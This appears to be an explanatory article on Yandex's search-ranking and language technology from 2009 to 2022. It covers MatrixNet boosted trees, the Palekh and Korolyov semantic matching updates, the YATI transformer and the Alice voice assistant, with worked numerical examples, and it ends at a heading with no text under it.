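# Yandex's language technology from search ranking to YaLM, 2009–2022

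## Learned ranking: MatrixNet, 2009

Yandex is a Russian technology company whose search engine went online in 1997 and is the most used in Russia. Yandex (2011) reported a 64.6% share of the country's search market in the second quarter of 2011, based on data from the traffic monitor LiveInternet. Its share was around 70% of queries in April 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex captures 70% of Russia’s search market, outpacing Google* (2026).

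Yandex's work on language between 2009 and 2022 began with a learned formula for scoring web pages. The company went on to use neural networks that compare the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page, launched a voice assistant in 2017, and openly released a large model that writes text in June 2022. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple calculations. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and training changes them a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model gives probabilities to sequences of words and can write text by repeatedly choosing the next piece.

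MatrixNet, the machine-learning method that Yandex launched in 2009, is neither a neural network nor a language model. It puts pages in order.

### The ranking problem

Most queries match far more pages than anyone will look at, often millions, so the quality of a search engine depends mainly on which pages come first. *Search Quality*, Yandex's public explanation of its system, reports almost 200 million queries a day, almost half of them unique. Nobody can order the results by hand for a query that has never been typed before, so the engine needs a general rule for ranking pages.

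The inputs to that rule are ranking factors, which are measured properties of a query, a page or the pair. Examples are the number of links to a page, the number of query words in its title and the region the query came from. For a long time engineers wrote the rule themselves. BM25, a well-known hand-made formula, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, with more weight for rare words.

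Learning to rank replaces the hand-made ranking rule with one that a program derives from examples. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes the usual set-up. Each example consists of a query, a page and a grade, for example on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect". A list of factor values represents the query and the page, and the program looks for a function that turns those values into a score that ranks well-graded pages at the top. At Yandex the grades come from assessors, whose job is to judge how well a page answers a query. Their judgements form the learning sample, which has to contain all kinds of queries in the same proportions as real searches.

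The program also needs a way to measure how good an order is. Since 2007 Yandex has used pFound, the probability that a user finds an answer. Ilya Segalovich, who helped create the search engine, gave the formula in Yandex's 2010 slides, *Machine Learning In Search Quality*. In this formula, the user reads down the list, each page satisfies the user with some probability, and the user may give up after each unsatisfying page. Suppose one page satisfies with probability 0.4 and another with 0.1, and the chance of giving up is 0.15. Then pFound is 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.451 with the better page on top, and 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.406 with the order reversed.

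### Adding up small trees

MatrixNet builds its formula by gradient boosting. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the factors that leads to a score. A single small tree scores pages poorly, so boosting adds together the scores of very many trees. The program fits the first tree to the grades, fits the second to the errors that remain, and continues in the same way, with each new tree correcting the sum so far.

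*BoostJet* (Patra, Roizner and colleagues, 2017), a paper with several Yandex co-authors on recommending goods in online shops, writes the step as Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + γ·hₘ(x). Here x is the list of factor values, Fₘ₋₁ is the sum of the trees so far and hₘ is the new tree. The number γ, called shrinkage, is small (the paper settled on 0.01 for its own task), so each tree makes only a fraction of the correction it could. The new tree fits the negative gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which each page's score should move to reduce the error fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, this is the grade minus the current score.

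(An order-based measure like pFound is awkward here, because it stays flat while scores change a little and jumps when two pages swap places. Ranking methods therefore follow the gradient of a smoother stand-in, such as the error on single grades or on pairs of pages.)

MatrixNet uses oblivious trees, a restricted kind of tree in which every node at a given level has the same question, with the same factor and threshold, whereas in an ordinary tree the second question can depend on the answer to the first. An oblivious tree of depth d therefore consists of d questions and a table of 2ᵈ scores. Patra and colleagues give six questions and 64 scores as typical for MatrixNet.

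Here is an invented example with two trees of depth 2. The first tree tests whether the title contains every word of the query and whether more than 100 sites link to the page. The second tests whether the query words appear next to each other in the text and whether the text is longer than 300 words.

| Answers to the two questions | Score in tree 1 | Score in tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0.1 | −0.2 |
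| no, yes | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| yes, no | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| yes, yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Page A is a recipe on a little-known site. It has the query words in its title but only 40 links (yes, no), and its text is long and contains the query words side by side (yes, yes). Page B is a list of headings on a popular site. It has the query words in its title and 5,000 links (yes, yes), but its text is only a few lines long and the query words are scattered through it (no, no). The first tree gives A 0.5 and B 0.8, so B ranks higher.

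Suppose assessors had graded A at 0.9 and B at 0.4. The errors after the first tree are +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. With γ at 0.5, the second tree corrects half of each error, adding 0.2 to A and taking 0.2 from B. A's total is now 0.7 and B's is 0.6, so A moves to the top. A third tree would start from the remaining errors.

The table form also makes the trees fast to use. The answers, written as ones and zeros, form a binary number that gives the score's position in the table. *Optimization of Decision Tree Evaluation Using SIMD Instructions* (2022) uses the example of true, false, true, which becomes 101, or entry 5. Because each tree takes less time, a formula can include more trees without running longer.

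### Why so many factors became usable

Overfitting occurs when a formula matches coincidences in its learning sample and then does badly on everything else. Yandex illustrates it with the query [apple]. In its example, two good answers in the sample both happen to be 2 KB in size, have a purple background and open with text that starts with "A". A program with many factors and few examples may treat this combination as what makes a page relevant to [apple]. Good pages about apples then rank lower if they are larger or have a white background.

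An ordinary tree can easily make this mistake. Once its first questions have cut the sample down to a handful of pages, the next question has to separate only those few, and "is the background purple?" may do it perfectly. An oblivious tree has to apply the same question to every group on a level. *Enhancing LambdaMART Using Oblivious Trees* (Modrý and Ferov, 2016) describes a selection rule of this kind. For each candidate question, the rule adds up the spread of target scores that remains within the resulting groups, weighted by group size, and it keeps the question with the smallest total. Separating two purple pages from the rest hardly changes that total.

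Shrinkage also helps limit overfitting by reducing each tree's influence. The model can still overfit, though. One entry in a 64-entry table may contain only two unusual pages, and Patra and colleagues warn that a very large number of boosting rounds may overfit.

Yandex concluded that it could add factors without collecting more judgements to match. The company wrote that MatrixNet builds its formula from "tens of thousands of factors". That figure probably counts combinations, or factors derived from other factors, since the ranking data set that Yandex released for a competition in 2009 had 245 per page. In Segalovich's chart, the formula grows from 0.02 KB in 2006 to 220 KB in 2009 and 120,000 KB in 2010. A later update, Obninsk, brought it to 280 MB, according to the Presidential Library's *Internet resources*.

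A formula of that size is too slow to run on every matching page. Segalovich described a sequence of rankers. The first narrows the candidates using properties that take little computation, such as a page's general standing. Later rankers use simple text measures like BM25, then a complex formula with all the factors, and potentially up to a million trees for the very top documents.

Learned ranking also let Yandex use many formulas instead of one. Segalovich's main example was geography. People in Moscow and Magadan who search for [wedding cake] need different pages, and Yandex served 77 Russian regions as well as neighbouring countries. Yandex first tried a single formula with an added factor for whether the user's region matched the page's. That formula was hard to get right because some regions had very poor local sites and lacked data for some factors, such as links. The alternative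 was to train separate formulas on local samples. Writing them by hand would have taken enormous labour, but a learning program only had to be run again on different data. Yandex could also treat classes of query such as music and shopping separately, and said it could adjust one class without harming the rest.

Segalovich acknowledged that the models no longer fitted into memory, that nobody could easily see why a formula ranked a page as it did, and that the number of factors was growing faster than the number of judgements. The last problem seems at odds with the public claim that MatrixNet resisted overfitting. It suggests that MatrixNet raised the number of usable factors a good deal but did not remove the limit on it.

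### How well it worked

Outsiders could not test MatrixNet directly. Pospelov (2013), who led a machine-learning team in Yandex's search quality department, called it "an open algorithm with a proprietary implementation". The evidence therefore comes from a contest, a test of the same kind of tree at another company, and Yandex's own figures.

The contest was the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge of spring 2010, for which 1,055 teams registered. Yahoo released factor values and grades from its own search engine, but not the queries or the pages. In the second track, competitors ranked pages for an Asian country with only 1,266 training queries from that country, though they could also use 19,944 queries from the United States. The organisers scored the entries on 3,798 further queries by expected reciprocal rank, a metric closely related to pFound.

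Igor Kuralenok of Yandex came first with 0.46348, followed by Ping Li of Cornell University with 0.46317 and another Yandex team with 0.46311. Chapelle and Chang tested the gap between first and second place and got a p-value of 0.712, which means that two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about 71% of the time. The result places Yandex in the leading group but is little evidence that Kuralenok's method was better than Li's.

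Sources differ on which method won the contest. Segalovich credits MatrixNet in his slides, but *Winning The Transfer Learning Track of Yahoo!’s Learning To Rank Challenge* (Gulin, Kuralenok and Pavlov, 2011) names YetiRank, a form of gradient boosting that compares pages in pairs and allows for uncertainty in the human grades. The winning team never used the American data, although the track was meant to test whether such data would help. MatrixNet and YetiRank are clearly closely related, but the contest did not measure the system that was ranking pages for Yandex's users.

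The first track, on the American data, is more informative about boosted trees in general. A strong text-matching formula scored 0.42853, plain boosted trees scored 0.46201, and the winning entry, from Microsoft, scored 0.46861. Most of the gain over text matching came from using boosted trees, and the refinements that separated the top teams added little.

To study the effect of tree shape, Modrý and Ferov of the Czech search company Seznam.cz compared the usual form of LambdaMART, a standard boosting method for ranking, with their own version built on oblivious trees. They used two data sets, one from Seznam.cz with 25,728 queries and 84 factors, and one from Microsoft with 10,000 queries and 136 factors. They split each into five parts, rotated the parts between training and testing, and tried 20 combinations of tree size and learning rate. They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which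 is higher when highly graded pages appear near the top of the first ten results.

Oblivious trees did better than ordinary trees in every combination. Their best score was 0.35% higher on the Seznam.cz data and 2.22% higher on Microsoft's. When the training set was cut to a tenth of its size, oblivious trees lost 5.12% of their score on average and ordinary trees lost 5.64%. The difference is slight, but one would expect it if oblivious trees overfit less. The ordinary trees came from a public software library and the oblivious ones from Seznam.cz's in-house program, so other differences between the two programs may account for some of the gain.

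In September 2011, Yandex began using MatrixNet to choose the ads it placed on other websites. It reported that the average clickthrough rate, the share of displayed ads that people click, grew by more than 20% in the first week (Yandex, 2011). The announcement mentions no control group that kept the old formula. The new formula also took in more factors, including users' online behaviour, so better data may explain part of the rise. The result shows that MatrixNet could predict ad clicks usefully, but it is weak evidence about search, where the task is to find the page that answers a question.

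### What the formula could not take in

Yandex released MatrixNet's successor, CatBoost, as open-source software in 2017, but MatrixNet was still in use in search five years later, according to *Optimization of Oblivious Decision Tree Ensembles Evaluation for CPU* (2022). Boosted trees remained hard to beat for weighing a large set of precomputed numbers.

MatrixNet learns how much weight to give to factors that people have designed, such as a count of matching words, a BM25 score or a number of links. It does not read the text itself. The query [car won't start in the cold] and a page titled "Dead battery in winter" share only the word "in", so factors that count matching words will rate the page as a poor answer, and boosting cannot recover a connection that none of the factors records. For common queries, the clicks of earlier users can make up for this. Nearly half of Yandex's queries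 were unique and had no such clicks, so the company needed a factor that measured closeness of meaning, which it later built with the neural networks of Palekh, Korolyov and YATI.

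## Comparing meanings: Palekh, Korolyov and YATI, 2016–2020

A long-tail query is so rare that the search engine has few or no past clicks to learn from. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yandex Palekh Algorithm Catches The Long Tail With Machine Learning* (2016) reports that Yandex handled about 100 million of them a day, roughly 40% of its queries. The term comes from a chart of queries ordered by frequency, which the Presidential Library's *Internet and Society* compares to a bird. A few very common queries form the beak, queries of middling frequency the body, and rare ones the tail.

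Many of these queries describe something whose name the user has forgotten. Someone looking for *Breaking Bad* might type [the American series about how they cook methamphetamine]. The title contains none of those words, and a new query has no past clicks.

Yandex first tried using past searches to match queries with pages. *The film in which there was soil*, a Yandex engineering post that circulates in English as a machine translation, describes two ways of doing this. From 2014, Yandex attached to each page the queries it had already answered well. A page that had answered [a series from Brazil about the meat king] could then match [the Brazilian series with a meat king and a milk king], because the two queries share words. Yandex also looked for differently worded queries that led people to choose the same sites. It treated these queries as interchangeable and searched with the words of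 both, which let it connect the meat king with the series title *Fatal Inheritance*. Both methods depend on records of earlier searches, which don't exist for a new query.

### Palekh

Yandex announced Palekh on 2 November 2016. It is named after a Russian town known for miniature paintings, which often show the long-tailed firebird. Palekh added a neural network that compared queries with page titles by meaning.

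Yandex describes the network as similar to DSSM (deep structured semantic model), a design that Microsoft researchers published in 2013. *Personalized Transformer-based Ranking for e-Commerce at Yandex* (2023), a paper from the company, credits DSSM as the first two-tower model. In a two-tower model, one network turns the query into a list of numbers, and another independently turns the document into a list of the same length. A simple formula then compares the two lists.

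Palekh's network took counts of letter trigrams and word bigrams as input, according to the trade site Russian Search News. Trigrams are runs of three letters, so "winter" gives win, int, nte and ter. They suit Russian, where a word's ending changes with its role in the sentence, because different forms of a word still share trigrams. For example, *zima* (winter) and *zimoy* (in winter) both contain "zim". Trigrams within words do not record word order, so [flights from Moscow to Kazan] and [flights from Kazan to Moscow] have the same trigrams. The two queries differ in their bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words.

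The output was a semantic vector of 300 numbers. Engineers do not assign a meaning to any of the 300. Training sets them so that texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the directions are:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the query's vector, p is the page's, and |q| is the length of q, which is the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

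This example uses invented vectors of three numbers instead of 300. The query is (2, 1, 0), one page is (2, 2, 1) and another is (0, 1, 2). The top of the fraction for the first page is 2×2 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 6. The lengths are √5 and √9, about 2.24 and 3, so the cosine is 6 / 6.71, or about 0.89. The top for the second page is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 1/5, or 0.20. The first page is therefore much closer in meaning to the query. Doubling all its numbers to (4, 4, 2) would not change its cosine, because the formula divides by length.

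Before training, the network's parameters are random, and so are its cosines. *The use of Siamese neural networks in the search*, a post from the rival Russian search engine Mail.ru, gives the general rule that training should raise the cosine for texts that belong together and lower it for texts that do not. Yandex used billions of logged queries, and what users did next, to decide which texts belonged together. Its training targets included whether a user clicked, the clickthrough rate, and "long clicks", after which the user stays on the page for some time. Yandex told Search Engine Roundtable that training on more targets worked better. One likely reason is that a click may show only that a title was tempting, while a long click is better evidence that the page was useful.

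Yandex used the same kind of network to compare queries with one another. For the methamphetamine query, it picked out [breaking bad] and what appears from a machine translation to be the series' Russian title. The network had no list of plots, so it could only have learned the connection from other people's searches. Palekh therefore still depended on clicks, but it added a way to apply what users had clicked after common queries to queries that no one had typed before.

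The cosine became one of about 1,500 ranking factors, and the formula that MatrixNet built determined how much it affected the order of results.

### Korolyov

Palekh evaluated only about 150 pages per query. Yandex still used a sequence of rankers. The first, L0, selected candidates from an index of millions of pages, and the last, L3, was the slowest and most thorough. Palekh's network ran only at L3 because it had to compute each title's vector while the user waited.

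Yandex acknowledged that this could lose good answers. The queries Palekh was meant for were probably affected most, because a page that shares few words with the query scores badly in the early stages and may be dropped before the network compares its title with the query.

Yandex released the remedy, Korolyov, on 22 August 2017, and announced it in *New Intelligent Search Algorithm “Korolyov”* (2017). It was named after a town near Moscow that is a centre of the Russian space programme. The main change was that Yandex computed each page's vector once, when it added the page to its index, and stored it. This was possible because a page's vector does not depend on the query. When a query arrived, the engine had to compute only the query's vector and the cosines. With 300 numbers per vector, each comparison takes about 300 multiplications, and 200,000 comparisons take about 60 million, which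 a single modern processor core can do in a fraction of a second. Storing the vectors required more space.

Yandex also built an index that does part of L0's work before anyone searches. For every word, and for popular pairs of words, it lists pages with a preliminary estimate of their relevance. Yandex assumed that if the lists for the separate words were long enough, some of the pages in them would be good answers to the whole query.

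With the time it saved, Yandex could also run neural networks at L1 and L2. Barry Schwartz writes in *Yandex upgrades search algorithm to better understand user searches* that Korolyov covered 200,000 pages per query, compared with 150 for Palekh. This is consistent with Yandex's statement that it could analyse a thousand times more documents.

Computing vectors in advance also left time to process a page's text as well as its title. Sources disagree on how much of the text Korolyov used. Yandex wrote that it examined "the entirety of web pages", while Russian Search News says that it used only some important excerpts. Even if Korolyov processed every word, a vector of a few hundred numbers cannot hold much of the detail of a long page.

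Even with the new vectors, Yandex still relied partly on matching words. In 2017 the networks ran from L1 onwards, and Yandex extended them to the earliest stage only later, so a page that shared no words with the query, or with any related query, could presumably fail to become a candidate. *Yandex releases new AI-based search algorithm*, in East-West Digital News, gives examples where some words do match, such as a few ingredients of a dish whose name the user does not know.

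Korolyov's output went into MatrixNet along with the other factors, and MatrixNet also began to learn from a new kind of data from Toloka, Yandex's crowdsourcing platform. Toloka pays members of the public for small tasks such as judging whether a page answers a query. Yandex had previously relied on its assessors for such judgements. According to a later user post on Habr, a Russian site for programmers, search tasks alone by then required millions of human ratings a month.

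Toloka's workers have less training than assessors, and some try to get paid without doing the work, for instance by running scripts. According to the Habr post, the platform can flag workers who answer too fast or disagree with the others, and clients can mix in control tasks, withhold payment until they accept the work, and pay other workers to check it. These measures catch carelessness more easily than honest misjudgement on a difficult query, which helps explain why Yandex kept its assessors.

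### YATI

Two large updates followed whose main changes did not involve meaning vectors. Andromeda, in November 2018, improved the quick answers that appear above the results, according to the search marketing firm SALT.agency. Yandex's *Our latest intelligent search update, Vega* describes doubling the size of the search index and training ranking networks on data from experts in several fields. The next change to the basic method came in November 2020 with YATI, "Yet Another Transformer with Improvements".

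A transformer is a neural network that computes each word's representation by weighing the other words in the text. It first gives every word, or piece of a word, a vector that also reflects its position. It then updates the vectors through a step called attention. From each word's vector the network computes three more, which engineers call the query, the key and the value (this "query" has nothing to do with a search query). To update one word, the network takes its query vector q and computes a score for every word j in the text:

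sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here kⱼ is the key of word j, d is the number of entries in a key, and the dot is the same sum of products as in the top of the cosine formula. The network turns the scores into weights wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ), which add up to 1. The word's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values, Σ wⱼvⱼ.

Suppose a page has the title "Dead battery in winter". For the word "dead", let the scores be 1 for "dead" itself, 2 for "battery" and 0 for "winter", leaving out "in". The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Two thirds of the new vector for "dead" comes from "battery", so this vector will differ from the one for "dead" in "dead languages". A transformer repeats this step over many layers.

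Attention can also work across two texts. If the input is the query [car won't start in the cold] followed by the title "Dead battery in winter", the network can use "winter" when it processes "cold", and "battery" when it processes "start", before it produces a score. Palekh and Korolyov had no such step. If a long car review covers price, fuel consumption and rust, a vector that Yandex computed in advance has to represent all three, so rust is only a small part of what a query about rust is compared with. A network that processes the query and the review together can give most of the weight to the passage about rust.

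The drawback is that each result applies to one pair of query and page, so the engine cannot compute it before the query arrives. *Improving Relevance Quality in Product Search using High-Precision Query-Product Semantic Similarity* (Bagheri Garakani, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Amazon, says that models of this type, known as cross-encoders, predict relevance well but need a great deal of computation to run across a whole search engine. Longer texts need even more, because every word has a score with every other, so ten times as many words means a hundred times as many scores. This may be why YATI splits longer articles into fragments. *How long has Yandex used machine learning as part of it’s algorithms*, from Russian Search News, reports that it does so and that it takes in articles of up to about ten sentences whole. YATI also had more sources of text about a page than Korolyov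 did, including the wording of links to it and the queries after which people had clicked on it.

Yandex trained YATI in steps, and the best available outline of them is second-hand, from the Habr post and Russian Search News. The first step was masked language modelling, in which the network learns to predict hidden words in a text from the rest of it. Here the text was a search query and a page title. If the hidden word is "battery" in the title above, the query about a car that won't start is a useful clue, so the training gives the network practice in relating queries to titles. Yandex then trained it on clicks to predict which page goes with which query. After that it tuned the network on relevance ratings, first from Toloka workers and then from its own specialists.

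The order makes sense because the most plentiful data is the least reliable. Logs supply an enormous number of queries and clicks at almost no cost, but clicks only roughly indicate relevance. Toloka ratings are scarcer and closer to what Yandex wants, and assessors' ratings are the scarcest and most reliable. A large network needs the plentiful data to learn the language at all, and the ratings can then correct its estimates of relevance.

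The developers said in ICT.Moscow's *Yandex has integrated a new neurotechnology into its search engine* (2020) that the new models were millions of times more complex than the old ones, and Yandex trained them on about 100 accelerators at once. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic that takes up most of a transformer's running time. Russian Search News reports that Yandex put eight in each server, which would make about a dozen servers. The chips have to keep exchanging results during training, and Yekaterina Serazhim, who worked on ranking at Yandex, said that moving data over the network becomes the difficulty once one chip is no longer enough.

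Serving results was a separate problem, because a search engine has only a few hundred milliseconds to respond. Yandex says only that it optimised YATI for the environment in which its search runs. The Czech search company Seznam.cz has given more detail about its own solution. *Siamese BERT-Based Model for Web Search Relevance Ranking*, by Kocián, Náplava and colleagues, describes a model with a transformer in each of two towers, which again let Seznam.cz compute page vectors in advance. This makes serving faster but removes attention between query and page. Engineers can also keep the joint model and apply it only to the last few candidate pages, or train a smaller network to imitate it.

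YATI scores text but does not generate it. Yandex turned to text generation with the YaLM models. According to Yandex, it later added them to search to rank quick answers and write captions.

### Yandex's claims and the comparison with Google

Yandex says that YATI improved the ranking of websites more than anything since MatrixNet in 2009. Tigran Khudaverdyan, then Yandex's deputy chief executive, called it the biggest change to the search engine in ten years when he presented it in the company's annual showcase, *Yet another Conversation 2020* (2020). Neither statement included a measurement of quality, such as pFound before and after the change.

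Search Engine Journal's *YATI & ERNIE* reports from Yandex's presentation that YATI would account for more than 50% of the final weighting. That figure describes how much the formula relies on YATI, not how much the results improved. If Korolyov's cosine and a few word-matching factors already captured most of what YATI captures, YATI could replace them and account for half the weighting while improving the order of results only a little. Russian Search News also reports a statement by Yandex specialists that YATI had completed its task "by 96%", without defining the task.

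The claim may well be true, but Yandex is the only direct source for it. Kocián and colleagues provide some indirect support, reporting that their transformer improved Seznam.cz's live search engine by more than 3%. That is a worthwhile gain for a mature system, though it comes from a different model, language and company.

Three years earlier, the IT entrepreneur Elbrus Latypov had been openly sceptical of Korolyov. In Realnoe Vremya's *Google developed an algorithm similar to Yandex’s Korolyov already in 2013*, he called it "rather a PR move" and likened it to Hummingbird, an update Google had introduced with less fanfare. He expected users to notice no difference for several years and thought Google's results were more relevant overall, though Yandex handled Russian queries better.

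Part of this criticism is right. Yandex was not the first to want a search engine that matches the meaning of a whole query, and the design of its network came from Microsoft. Google's RankBrain, a machine-learning system for interpreting queries, preceded Palekh by about a year. When Schwartz asked, Yandex said that the two technologies "do look quite similar" but that it did not know exactly how RankBrain worked (*Yandex launches new algorithm named Palekh to improve search results*). Google and the Chinese search company Baidu were also ahead of YATI. Google brought its transformer BERT into search in 2019, and early reports put its reach at 10% of queries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Yandex’s Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Algorithms*. Baidu introduced its own model, ERNIE, the same year.

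Latypov's comparison of the technology itself is weaker. He conceded that both companies keep their algorithms secret, but inferred that the algorithms were almost the same because the results looked alike. Two engines can return the same page for very different reasons. An update also isn't mere publicity just because another company had the idea first. Running a network on 200,000 pages per query instead of 150 is substantial engineering.

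Shortly after the launch, the news site Russia Beyond the Headlines (RBTH) tested Yandex and Google on five queries. *Search engine battle* (2017) favours Google on three. For [White supremacy nazi] and [No visas for Russians], both engines found relevant pages, but Google's included deeper analysis or fresher news. For [Fat spread from roasted peanuts], Google recognised peanut butter, while Yandex gave advice on roasting peanuts. Both failed on [This guy who made the iPhone]; they returned instructions for building a phone and did not put Steve Jobs first. For [Strong macho president], they returned different politicians, and RBTH did not pick a winner.

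The peanut butter query is the most informative of the five because it describes a thing without naming it, which is what Korolyov was supposed to handle. But five queries are far too few to rank two search engines, and RBTH gives no scoring method beyond the writer's impression. It prints the queries in English without stating which language the writer typed them in. If they were typed in English, the test largely failed to cover the kind of Russian searches on which Yandex had trained its network. RBTH also had no results from before the update, so even a fair win for Google would not show whether Korolyov had improved Yandex.

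## Holding a conversation: Alice, 2017

Alice (Alisa in Russian) is the voice assistant that Yandex launched on 10 October 2017, seven weeks after releasing Korolyov. People speak or type to it in Russian, and it looks things up, opens other Yandex services or chats. Alice had to choose a single reply that suited whatever someone had just said, whereas a search engine using Korolyov could list ten pages that suited a query and let the user choose.

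*Challenges of Building an Intelligent Chatbot* (Chizhik and Zherebtsova, 2020) makes researchers' usual distinction between task-oriented dialogue and open conversation. In task-oriented dialogue, the user wants something done, such as getting a forecast or setting an alarm. There is a right outcome, so engineers can count failures, such as a forecast for the wrong city. Open conversation has no such outcome. Thousands of replies to "I'm bored" would be acceptable, and people would disagree about which is best.

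Alice began as a task-based assistant, which Yandex released in beta in May 2017. When Yandex showed it to Vladimir Putin that September, the state news agency TASS reported that Alice could talk only about the weather and city routes, though it was also programmed to make jokes. At the launch, Yandex wrote that it had recently added a "chit-chat" engine, a neural network for conversations about anything. In its press release, Yandex (2017) called Alice the first conversational assistant "not restricted to a set of predefined scenarios".

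### From a spoken request to an answer

The fullest outline of how Alice works is a summary by 54origins. It is undated and cites no sources, so some details may not apply to the October 2017 version.

The first step is speech recognition, which turns sound into text. Alice uses SpeechKit, a Yandex toolkit that the company already had in other products. The usual measure of such a program is the word error rate:

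WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person spoke. If someone asks "What will the weather be in Moscow tomorrow" and the program replaces "Moscow" with another word and leaves out "tomorrow", the rate is 2/8, or 25%.

Denis Filippov, Yandex's head of speech technologies, said in the press release that Alice's word error rate was near human level and that Yandex had the world's most accurate recognition of Russian. In *Alice Skills Platform* (2018), Mikhail Bilenko, the company's head of machine intelligence, wrote that SpeechKit could label voice data better than an average person. Neither gave a figure or described the recordings. People also mishear more in a noisy street than in a quiet room, so "near-human" means little without the test conditions. Word error rate also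 counts a wrong case ending on a Russian word as much as a wrong city, which is a weakness when measuring an assistant.

Next, an intent classifier identifies what the user wants. According to 54origins, it uses the nearest-neighbours method, which compares a new phrase with stored examples and gives it the label of the closest ones. "Will I need an umbrella?" might be closest to "Is it going to rain?", which is labelled "weather". This method lets engineers add a task by adding examples of how people ask for it.

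A second program, the semantic tagger, picks out the details. In the weather question, it would mark "Moscow" as a place and "tomorrow" as a date. It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward from earlier words. The tagger produces several possible readings, and Alice reweights them according to the conversation so far.

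The details go to a dialogue manager, which follows hand-written rules and does no learning. It treats each task as a form with blanks. The weather form might have one blank for the place and another for the date. Once the form is complete, the manager can get the forecast and compose an answer.

An example from Yandex shows why the form has to stay open for more than one question. A user asks for the weather in Moscow and then says, "And what about Peter?", using a slang name for St Petersburg. The second question does not mention weather, and "Peter" could be a person. With the weather form still open, "Peter" more likely means the city, so the manager can replace Moscow with St Petersburg and keep the rest of the form. In a harder example from the press release, Alice recommends a café and the user asks how to get there. "There" refers to the café in Alice's answer, so the manager needs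 a record of what both Alice and the user said.

If the intent classifier is not confident, another classifier chooses between web search and the chit-chat engine. If it mistakenly sends a factual question to chit-chat, the user may get a fluent reply with no factual basis.

Finally, speech synthesis reads the answer aloud. SpeechKit combined neural networks with gradient boosting, the method behind MatrixNet. The voice is based on that of Tatyana Shitova, who dubbed the computer companion Samantha in the Russian version of the film *Her*.

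### Choosing a reply or generating one

Form-filling doesn't help with a remark like "I'm bored", which has no blanks to fill. For open conversation, a program can either choose a reply from a stored collection or generate a new one.

*Two are Better than One* (2016), a paper on combining the two methods, describes choosing a reply as a kind of search. Its system stores tens of millions of pairs, each containing one person's remark and another's reply. It first removes very common words from the user's message and finds up to 1,000 pairs whose remarks share the most words with what remains. A slower program then compares the user's message with both halves of each pair, using measures such as word overlap and the cosines of word vectors, and ranks the replies. Yandex's search engine narrows down web pages in much the same way.

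A program that generates replies uses a language model. It works out a probability for each possible first word given the conversation c, picks one, and repeats the calculation with that word included:

P(reply | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word of the reply and wₙ is the last. If "Don't" has a probability of 0.3 as the first word of a reply to "I'm sad", and "worry" has a probability of 0.5 after "Don't", then the probability that the reply begins with "Don't worry" is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The model then either ends the reply there or adds another word.

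A stored reply is usually grammatical because a person wrote it, and engineers can delete it if it is offensive. But a collection of stored replies is unlikely to include a good one for someone whose cat has just got stuck in a lift. A language model can write a reply that mentions both the cat and the lift, but it may also write nonsense, and nobody can read everything it might produce. MIT Technology Review's *In Russia, There’s an AI Helper That Makes Fun of You* describes a 2015 Google chatbot that was trained on computer help-desk logs and gave some remarkably good answers and many bizarre ones.

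### Which method Alice used

Alice reminded the magazine's writer of that Google system, but the writer was comparing how the two programs behaved. Yandex's launch announcements mention a neural network but don't specify whether it chose or generated replies. Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* reports that the company had not revealed how the app worked.

The better evidence suggests that Alice's chit-chat engine chose its replies from a set of candidates. According to 54origins, the engine was a network similar to DSSM, the two-tower design that Yandex had adapted for Palekh. It compared the conversation so far with a candidate reply, much as Palekh compared a query with a page title.

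*Method and computer device for selecting a current context-specific response*, a patent by Kuznetsov, Alipov and Yangel, describes a system of the same general kind. The system stores fragments of conversation together with the replies that followed, and a neural network computes vectors for both. It then ranks each stored reply by how similar the current conversation is to the stored conversation and to the reply itself. The inventors filed the Russian version, *Method and a Computer Device for Selecting a Current Context-Dependent Response* (2019), on 29 December 2017, less than three months after Alice's launch.

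An invented example shows why both are useful. A user says "I am sad". One stored conversation has "I am so sad today", followed by "Me too, my exam is on Friday". The two openings are nearly the same, so the first similarity is 0.9, but the reply makes little sense for this user and gets 0.3. In another, "Everything is going wrong" precedes "No one said it was going to be easy". The opening is less similar, at 0.6, but the reply fits well, at 0.8. If both similarities count equally, the second reply wins by 0.7 to 0.6. (Bilenko told MIT Technology Review that people who told Alice they were sad were quite likely to hear almost exactly this.)

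The early engine probably chose its replies from a stored set, since the patent abstract and the 54origins summary agree and the filing date fits. However, the abstract mentions neither Yandex nor Alice, and the summary is second-hand, so this is not confirmation from Yandex. When Yandex's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, showed Alice to Putin, he said that the answers were not programmed in advance and that the same question could get different ones. This is compatible with both methods. Even with stored replies, nobody has to match them to questions in advance, and the preceding conversation can change how they are ranked.

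If the engine did work this way, it shared its basic design with Palekh and Korolyov, including the option of computing the stored vectors in advance. The main difference would be that its training examples came from conversations instead of search logs. At least one Alice developer had also worked on search, though on images rather than text. Moscow State University interviewed this developer, who led a ten-person group on the Alice beta. The developer had worked on the quality of Yandex's image search before leaving for Microsoft in 2012, and later returned to Yandex to work on neural networks, which the developer called the most effective approach to dialogue.

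### The first replies

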